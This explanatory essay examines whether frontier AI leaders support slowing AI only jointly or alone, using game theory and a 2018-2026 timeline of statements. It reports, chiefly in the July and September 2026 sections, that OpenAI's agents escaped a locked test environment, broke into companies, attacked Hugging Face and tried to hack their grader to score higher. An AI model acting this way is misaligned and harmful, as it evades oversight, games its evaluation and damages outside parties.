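# Conditional and unilateral support for slowing AI among frontier developers

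## What it means to support slowing AI alone or only together

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole field to slow down, and leaders at the other three agreed within a day. Connor Martin recounts this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* and adds that none of the companies seemed willing to go first without some assurance that the others would not take advantage.

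Conditional support is willingness to slow down provided that named others do so too. A unilateral slowdown means slowing down whatever rivals do. Many people in the industry endorse the first but not the second. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he answered "I think so". The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) takes this exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. Google DeepMind went on training models, and so did its rivals. According to the Times of India article *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026), every one of them was still building what it said it feared. This could be hypocrisy, but a sincere person in the same position might do the same.

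### Why slow down, and slow down what

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, from a delay of weeks to a full stop. The main argument for one is that safety work takes time. This work includes alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and keeping people from misusing models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but does not write on its behalf, argues that humanity fails if developers lack the time, at each stage, to make sure the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity. He thinks this holds even if AIs do most of the alignment research, since they need time too.

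*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. Amodei wrote that this had sped up the field drastically since about the summer. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. Amodei thinks proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

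A developer can slow AI at several points. Anthropic used four of them in the autumn of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors.

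Holding back a release costs revenue, but the developer's own researchers can still use the model, so capabilities inside the company may keep improving. Customers might never notice the 14-day wait, but it adds two weeks to each cycle of the self-improvement loop. Starting training late delays everything that depends on the new model.

Amodei recommended that the law require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. His company, Anthropic, has adopted a 14-day wait, which it will try by itself.

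A pause is the stricter kind of slowdown, in which training of more capable models stops for a time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants "pacing the frontier", his term for slowing capability gains so that safety work keeps up, without halting training. Martin traces the preference to a kind of fatalism in the industry. On this view, someone will build the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical, but slowing down a little might allow time for guardrails. Hassabis in January and Amodei in September were therefore endorsing different things, since Hassabis was answering a question about a pause.

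The term "pacing" is still vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes input limits (less computing power for AI development), safety gates (no further development until a model passes a standard) and speed limits (only so much progress in a given period). He complains that nobody knows which of these "pacing" means, and that using the word is much easier than defending any one of these flawed mechanisms. A chief executive can therefore support pacing without agreeing to any specific restriction.

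### Two questions, and who "the others" are

It helps to split the question "do you support a slowdown?" in two. Would you slow if the others did? Would you slow if they did not? Someone who says yes to both will slow regardless. Yes and then no is conditional support. Two noes mean opposition to slowing at all. (The remaining combination, slowing only if the others race, is the logic of the game of chicken.)

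A developer or country can slow down regardless of what rivals do by "burning a lead" or, at a greater sacrifice, by "dropping out of the race", in Carlsmith's terms. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's or country's present capability. A company three months ahead can spend six weeks on safety work and still be in front if its rivals keep to their old pace. Once the lead is gone, slowing further means falling behind, and the rivals who carry on still pose the risks that worried the company.

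The clearest statement of the conditional position is one that Anthropic published in June 2026. The company wrote that it expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", as quoted by Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication. "We expect that we would" is a forecast rather than a promise. Until February, Anthropic's safety policy had gone further, with a pledge to stop training if capabilities far outstripped safety research. The company dropped the pledge partly because, as an executive said in remarks relayed by the news site Semafor, it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

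Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came close to rejecting both unilateral and conditional slowing in July, when he described the rival labs' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and tight control of AI as "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that Meta's chief scientist signed a letter in favour of pacing on the same day. Zuckerberg has since suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving users, which would be a kind of input limit. Leicht mentions the cynical reading that Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs anyway.

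A developer's position can also depend on the level of danger. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not make stopping depend on what rivals do. Taken at face value, he supports slowing conditionally at today's level of risk and unilaterally at some higher level, which he does not specify.

Conditional support also varies by who has to join. "The others" might be two or three American rivals, every frontier company worldwide, or China as a country. Amodei's September plan has three steps that require progressively wider cooperation: one that Anthropic takes alone, one that companies in democracies take together with government help, and one that needs agreement with authoritarian governments. The step for Anthropic alone was to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like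 access who check that a developer keeps its safety commitments. This makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development.

A developer's promise to slow down only if others do is less likely to take effect the more companies or countries it depends on. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The economist Christian Catalini responded by asking why China would wait if the American labs slowed down.

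In the November passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If those figures are right, the American companies could slow down together by a few months and stay ahead of China, though one acting alone might fall behind its American competitors. A leader who insists on Chinese participation is therefore asking for more than a short slowdown needs. A long slowdown would need that participation, and Carlsmith treats international restraint as the hardest case because a government can set rules for every company in its country, but no such body exists between countries.

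### Two games behind one sentence

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must either slow or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better, and the payoff covers everything the company cares about, including money, standing and the chance that AI goes badly for everyone.

The first table is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races.

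| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing, so A slows. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing, so A races. The outcome is stable if both companies slow or both race. Which of these they reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, A should slow only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to slow.

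The second table is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Only the payoff for racing alone has changed, from 3 to 5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by racing whether B slows (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have gotten 4 each if both had slowed.

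Suppose A tells B, "I would slow if you did." In the assurance game this is true, because slowing is in A's own interest if B slows. In the prisoner's dilemma, following through would go against A's interest, because A gains by racing once B has slowed. But A still has a reason to say it, since B might believe it and slow. Even in the assurance game, a nervous A that has already decided to race would rather B slowed, because A then gets 3 instead of 2. Game theorists call a statement like this cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. It can be sincere, and it may help two wary companies settle on the better outcome, but it gives B little evidence about which payoff table A faces.

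"I would not slow alone" also doesn't reveal which game a company is playing, since slowing alone has a payoff of 0 in both tables. A company that declines to slow alone may be a sincere player of the assurance game or an opportunist in the prisoner's dilemma. This weakens the popular retort that the labs could simply stop, true as it is. The White House science adviser told them they were free to stop if they thought their products dangerous, and a former Microsoft executive wrote that "They could just stop." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) opens with a remark by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called racing forward at all costs "absurd" given the stakes. His remark shows that he dislikes the outcome in which everyone races, but it doesn't distinguish the two games, because all players dislike that outcome in both.

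Journalists mostly use the second table, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Martin also calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but his description of companies that want assurance before they slow fits the first table at least as well. In a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance that a rival would slow would not help, because the company would then gain by not slowing itself.

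Carlsmith argues that AI development may well be an assurance game, which he calls a stag hunt. In his example with two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing while the rival waits therefore adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that.

Carlsmith puts no values on the surviving worlds, but made-up ones show that the argument depends on how much each side believes a slowdown would help. Let a world led by your side be worth 1, a world led by the rival 0.5, a shared one 0.75, and extinction 0. Joint patience is then worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and rushing alone is worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, so you would keep to a joint slowdown without anyone forcing you. Suppose instead that joint patience brings the risk down only to 40%. It is then worth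 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 from rushing alone but more than the 0.35 from a joint rush that each side is equally likely to win. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither side's values have changed.

Some players may fit neither table. Carlsmith points out that an actor who does not believe in the danger may race whatever others do, and may not even want a deal in which everyone slows. He also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in an assurance game, because companies that assume their rivals will race will race too.

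### What could tell the two apart

A costly signal is an act that an insincere speaker would find too damaging to imitate. Anthropic's November delay may be one, but it is hard to tell. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 employees, on top of dozens already moved, from building models to safety and security work. Yet Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and even an insincere company would accept a delay that investors reward. However, that morning's share price reflects only investors' guess about how much the delay will hurt Anthropic. The main harm would come later, if a rival used the six weeks to pull ahead.

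Public statements can show what a leader endorsed and on what condition, and they can expose contradictions, but they are poor evidence of sincerity. Written policies commit a company a little more, though it can rewrite them. Conduct is better evidence, if one can distinguish a delay made for safety from one that would have happened anyway. Employees see decisions that outsiders do not, but those who speak up are not a random sample of the staff.

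Formal models can show which payoffs would make conditional support honest, but they can't measure the actual payoffs. In experiments the payoffs are known because researchers set them. Volunteers play games like the two above for small sums, and the researchers watch whether they keep their word. No one knows how far the results apply to the head of a trillion-dollar company. Law and diplomacy affect whether the condition could ever be met. If competition law forbids American companies to agree on a slowdown, or if no one can check what Chinese developers are doing, a leader can say "I would if they did" for years without anyone testing whether they mean it. History offers a few cases, involving other technologies and rivals, in which one party did stop first, and a record of whether the others followed.

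## What lab leaders said from 2018 to August 2026

OpenAI's 2018 charter has a clause about assisting other organisations, instead of racing them, in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at almost any mental task). Since then, the heads of the leading labs have endorsed limits on the pace of AI development, a pause and a watchdog, nearly always on the condition that others take part.

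### The 2023 pause letter and the replies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, made a much more immediate request of the labs. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and "include all key actors". The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, the labs would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit.

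It is unclear what the signatories wanted one lab to do if the others carried on. In the opening line they call on every lab to pause immediately, but the pause has to include all key actors, and no lab can achieve that alone. They also didn't say how anyone would check that labs had paused.

Kahn (2023) reported that by 29 March the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Musk founded xAI the same year. This did not strictly break the letter's terms, since the pause covered only systems stronger than GPT-4, and a new company could train models for months before reaching that level. But the pause would have suited him, because OpenAI could not have trained stronger models while xAI caught up.

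The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all declined to sign the letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI explained at an MIT event in April that he thought it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 anyway. He also agreed with "parts of the thrust" (Business Today, 2023) and pointed out that OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. In May he told a US Senate hearing that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023).

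So OpenAI expected to do more or less what the letter asked, but would not promise to. It doesn't deserve much credit for this, because a lab that has just finished one large model may need months to prepare the next, whether or not it is worried about safety. A lab can also change its plans the day a rival releases something better, while dropping a public promise would at least embarrass it.

Shortly before the letter, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute", meaning the computing power that goes into new models. The letter quoted this passage and added: "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI also said that it would itself "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the harms of releasing its models came to outweigh the benefits. This offer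 covered releases but not training, and OpenAI would decide when it applied.

On 22 May 2023, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year. An international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would back the agreement and could audit and restrict any project above a threshold. Companies could start on parts of this voluntarily. *Governance of superintelligence* gave no figure for the yearly limit and no way to measure it.

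They also argued against stopping altogether. They said the benefits were too large, the cost of building such systems was falling, more groups were trying, and a ban would need "something like a global surveillance regime" that might fail anyway. A speed limit would probably have the same problem, since someone would have to catch whoever exceeded it. OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use, but that would help to enforce a ban too. The better argument for a limit is that companies might gain less by cheating on it than on a ban, because they could still make some progress legally.

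In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares OpenAI's approach to an imaginary pledge by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A company that promises restraint at some unspecified future point can always say that the point has not arrived. The comparison is unfair, however, if AI in 2023 was too weak to justify slowing down.

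At the end of May, Altman did sign a one-sentence public statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but did not call for a slowdown. Hassabis and Amodei also signed. Fortune (2023) noted that many of the signatories had not signed the pause letter.

Hassabis later gave an interviewer two objections to the pause letter. The first was that a pause by the signatories alone would be useless. The whole world would have to join, including China, and he asked who would have monitored it. The second was that even a universal pause would make the race worse. He argued that chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so by the end a gifted programmer in a garage might have as much computing power as a data centre has today. In his view, the race would then involve many developers who didn't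 know each other, instead of the current few leading developers, who all do.

This matters more the longer the pause lasts. Suppose, as a round number, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. It would grow 32-fold in ten years but only about 1.2-fold in six months. Hassabis's argument is therefore a good one against a long ban on training that leaves chipmaking alone, but a weak one against the six-month pause the letter asked for.

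### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to* (2025), he wanted the company to stop endangering lives through AI development and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk people's lives. Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks into the strike, Anthropic had not publicly responded.

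Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a similar hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter did. He wanted Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. Within about a week, Trazzi fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued.

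A yes to Trazzi would have revealed little, because it would not have bound Hassabis to anything. A refusal would have been more informative, though he might have refused because he was worried about investors or competition law, or did not want to reward a hunger strike. The closest thing to an answer came four months later.

### Davos, January 2026

Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis at Davos on 20 January (date from Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). She asked almost exactly what Trazzi had asked, which was whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies around the world were willing to pause too.

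Chang had asked only about companies, but after his "I think so", Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation "or even the West" would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. He called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". In *Hassabis on the future of AI*, the journalist Robert Wright called the original yes "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected the other companies to agree any time soon.

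Hassabis's yes is also hard to reconcile with his argument about the programmer in the garage. Chang's question assumed that everyone would join the pause, but chips would keep improving during a worldwide pause too. Perhaps he had a short pause in mind. He also said that his dream was for the world's best researchers to take the final steps to AGI together, in an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. If that laboratory permanently replaced the race, better chips could not intensify a later one.

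At the same Davos meeting, Hassabis and Amodei spoke together in a session called "The Day After AGI". According to the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, but that it "would require some coordination". He expected AGI in roughly five to ten years. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, and said he preferred Hassabis's timeline.

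Amodei then asked himself why they could not slow down to it. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down.

Amodei also said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. He did not explain what working it out would involve, or how far ahead of China the two companies would need to be before they started. At the end of the session, Hassabis repeated that a slower arrival would be better for the world. Beddoes replied that he and Amodei could do something about that, but neither man offered to.

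Hassabis was more positive about a slowdown caused by shortages than about one that developers had to choose. Before Davos he spoke to Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, about shortages of memory chips and other parts that were holding the industry back. "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast", he said. Google was planning an enormous expansion of its data centres at the time, which isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a shortage also slows rivals.

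### Proposals for a brake, June to August 2026

On 4 June Anthropic endorsed having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, which falls short of endorsing a pause. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and the company thought recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told CNN his position was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

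Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, quotes Anthropic's condition as requiring "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab alone would change who was in the lead without giving the world a chance to deliberate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had said in February that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

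If Kaplan is right, even a completely unselfish company would keep going, though his argument doesn't rule out burning a lead.

Anthropic also wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continued while others paused could take the lead. This describes a prisoner's dilemma. If the incentive is as strong for Anthropic as for its rivals, they would need to verify its pause as much as it would need to verify theirs.

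Critics noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing days before the post, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said the company wanted people to talk about "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, complained that Anthropic was racing ahead while asking the government to protect people from it. The company has rejected his earlier accusation that it uses safety talk to slow its rivals through regulation. Marcus may be right about the motive, but he and Anthropic would predict the same behaviour from the company as long as no other lab takes up the offer.

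Four days later, OpenAI published its own plan, *Built for broad benefit*, in which Altman and Pachocki (2026) favoured an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not offer to slow OpenAI alone. The first of their three company goals was to build an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Anthropic wanted a brake because of this kind of automation, but Altman and Pachocki thought alignment research could not progress fast enough without automation. They also expected automated AI research to determine the pace of the whole field, so OpenAI was working on the main thing it might later ask an international body to slow.

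That summer, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration to regulate model releases. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release. Amodei thought harsher measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". By September he was calling for the whole field to slow down.

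Hassabis published a rival design on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US standards body, paid for mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government, much like the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. If things became serious enough, the body could also coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year and claimed that the other major lab leaders agreed with the general idea.

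In January Hassabis said that a pause by the West alone would be no use. In July he was willing to begin with the United States and hope that other countries followed. This made the first step much easier to take, but the watchdog's main power, a ban on selling untested models in America, is poorly suited to slowing development. It gives a Chinese company that sells nothing there no reason to slow down, and it doesn't stop an American company from training stronger models for its own use. To coordinate a slowdown, the watchdog would need to see inside the labs' training programmes, and Hassabis did not say how it would do that or what evidence would trigger one.

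A week later OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause was unilateral, but it was a response to OpenAI's own accident rather than to the general pace of AI. On 29 July Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

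"Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' statement to Washington, had come out the day before. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei signed it, as did several other Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki of OpenAI. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone.

### A condition that nobody met

By the end of August 2026, none of these conditions had been met. Hassabis and the others could therefore keep training models without breaking their word, and we cannot tell from their statements what they would do if their rivals stopped.

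The leaders' reasons are the more useful part of these statements. Amodei said that chip sales to China stood in the way of a deal with Hassabis. If the sales end and the two companies still make no deal, he will need a new reason. It would also be telling if a speaker asked for more participants whenever the original group came close to agreeing. Hassabis did ask for a larger group during his interview with Chang, but by July he was willing to start with a smaller one.

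If the labs are in an assurance game, the statements may also have helped a little. After July 2026, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each knew that the other two claimed to want a slower pace, though they lacked a reason to believe it.

| Speaker | What they endorsed, and on what condition | Offer to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2023 | Six-month pause above GPT-4, with all key actors or by government order | None |
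| OpenAI, 2023 | Agreed limits on the growth of compute or capability, among the leading developers | To change its release plans if harms outweighed benefits |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | A pause, if the whole world agrees at least on minimum standards | None |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A slower pace, if China slows under an enforceable deal or cannot buy American chips | None |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The option to pause, if well-resourced labs in several countries verifiably stop too | None |
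| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Slowing "when needed", through an international organisation | None |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A slowdown among frontier labs, if a US-led standards body coordinates it | None |
| Altman, July 2026 | Pacing AI as models grow more capable, in talks with the White House | None for the future, though OpenAI had paused training after its breach |

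## The call to slow down together since September 2026

In early September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the threat AI posed to humanity (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, while the warning was still in the news. He proposed a plan for the whole field to slow down and immediately committed Anthropic to one part of it.

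### Amodei's argument for slowing now

Amodei's two reasons were the recent speed-up from recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the grader scoring them.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a more skilled swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This assumes that the agents' abilities improve quickly while their behaviour does not, and that defenders fail to keep up. Anthropic and others have had similar, milder incidents, so he asks every frontier company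 to act as if the attack had been its own.

Amodei argues that if developers had slowed down in 2023, nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for alignment research.

This argument is good for technical research but weaker for the other uses of a slowdown. Amodei also wants time for the public to debate how to use AI, and the public could have started that debate in 2023.

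The three steps of Amodei's plan need not happen in strict order, and Anthropic has committed to one of them, embedded evaluators, unilaterally. It promised to give an outside team, such as the AI testing organisation METR, desks, access badges and company laptops. The team would check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei also wants governments to make Anthropic's rivals do the same.

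Under "democratic coordination", frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. "Global coordination" would require the cooperation of other governments, including China's. According to ABC News, Amodei thought the easiest deal would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought getting rival countries to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

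Everything in the September plan that would directly slow development therefore depended on someone other than Anthropic. Amodei was open about this. He presented one attraction of a coordinated strategy as giving developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead.

### What the other leaders endorsed

About an hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it on X with the words "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that Musk had stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter. He did not say in the post which of the steps he supported or whether SpaceXAI would slow down.

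That summer Musk had told *The Economist* that competitors should get a week or two to review each new model. He argued that they understand the technology better than officials and have an incentive to keep each other honest (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Rivals would also have an incentive to exaggerate any flaws they found, and a review of finished models would not limit training.

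Altman posted at 12:30 p.m.: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He committed to more than Musk did. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. This is close to an offer to act alone, though he offered safety work rather than a particular delay. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026.

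Altman later explained on X what he meant by pacing. AI progress would still be rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs, which he thought were well worth it. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This standard is hard to verify because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone, and a company could meet it by adding a single test to its schedule.

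Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman, did not respond until 7 p.m. He wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the direction is correct", but that "The details need working through". He had published a rival plan for a standards body in July, so those details presumably included which plan to use.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he said the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needed to include other countries, other fields and academia.

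The four leaders agreed that AI development should slow, but in these first responses none of them said by how much, when to start, or what he would do if the others carried on. Only Altman also took on an obligation, one that Anthropic had already accepted unconditionally.

### The companies that disagreed

Zuckerberg rejected coordination, arguing that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive "to move at the pace required to train its models safely" and can do so by itself. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported later in the month that he thought AI companies could pause development over safety concerns.

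On paper, this is more demanding than conditional support, because a company that finds its own model unsafe has to slow down whatever its rivals do. It is also softer than what he said in July. But Meta would decide for itself what pace was safe, so the principle does not commit it to any slowdown it would not have chosen anyway.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies much of the industry with chips. He said that each company should pace itself until it was confident it was releasing something the market would appreciate, and that "we don't need any new laws". He has also said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia sells more chips when they do, which gives him a financial interest in that view but doesn't make it wrong.

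Zuckerberg and Huang rely on the market to punish unsafe companies, and Zuckerberg adds that these companies face "significant liability" for harm. These pressures work fairly well for ordinary defects, because customers leave and victims sue, but less well for the dangers in Amodei's essay. OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, who can't punish the company by leaving because they aren't its customers. A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage could bankrupt most companies before they had paid for all of it, and human extinction would leave no one to sue. So a company may pay for only a small part of the damage from a disaster while keeping the profits from moving quickly, and it will then move faster than is good for everyone else.

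### Sacks's challenge

Late that Saturday, David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI and still led the president's council of science advisers, replied to the labs on X. He told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks had no objection to pacing, only to what the companies wanted along with it. He wrote that they should stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel" and stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability.

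Berkowitz quotes the threat that came with the dare: "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to protect itself or keep competitors out.

Sacks himself doubts the danger, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that "this is becoming a panic". But his challenge does not depend on that doubt, because he is accusing the companies of not acting on their own beliefs. He is right that they need nobody's permission to slow down, but it is less clear that a company which asks for rules first must want something other than safety.

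His inference works well against a company worried mainly about its own models. If Anthropic thinks its agents might escape and attack strangers, it can reduce that risk by not training stronger ones, whatever its rivals do. Suppose four developers were equally likely to produce a destructive swarm. If one stopped and the others carried on as before, about a quarter of the risk would go away. Kaplan's claim in February that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" is too strong for accidents of this kind.

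Sacks's argument works badly against someone who thinks that stopping alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company is first to build the most dangerous models and 20% if a careless one is, and that each is equally likely to be first. The overall risk is 15% while both compete and 20% if the careful company drops out. Suppose also that the risk falls to 5% if both slow down together. Someone who cared only about safety would then ask for a joint slowdown but refuse to stop alone, which Sacks treats as proof of bad faith.

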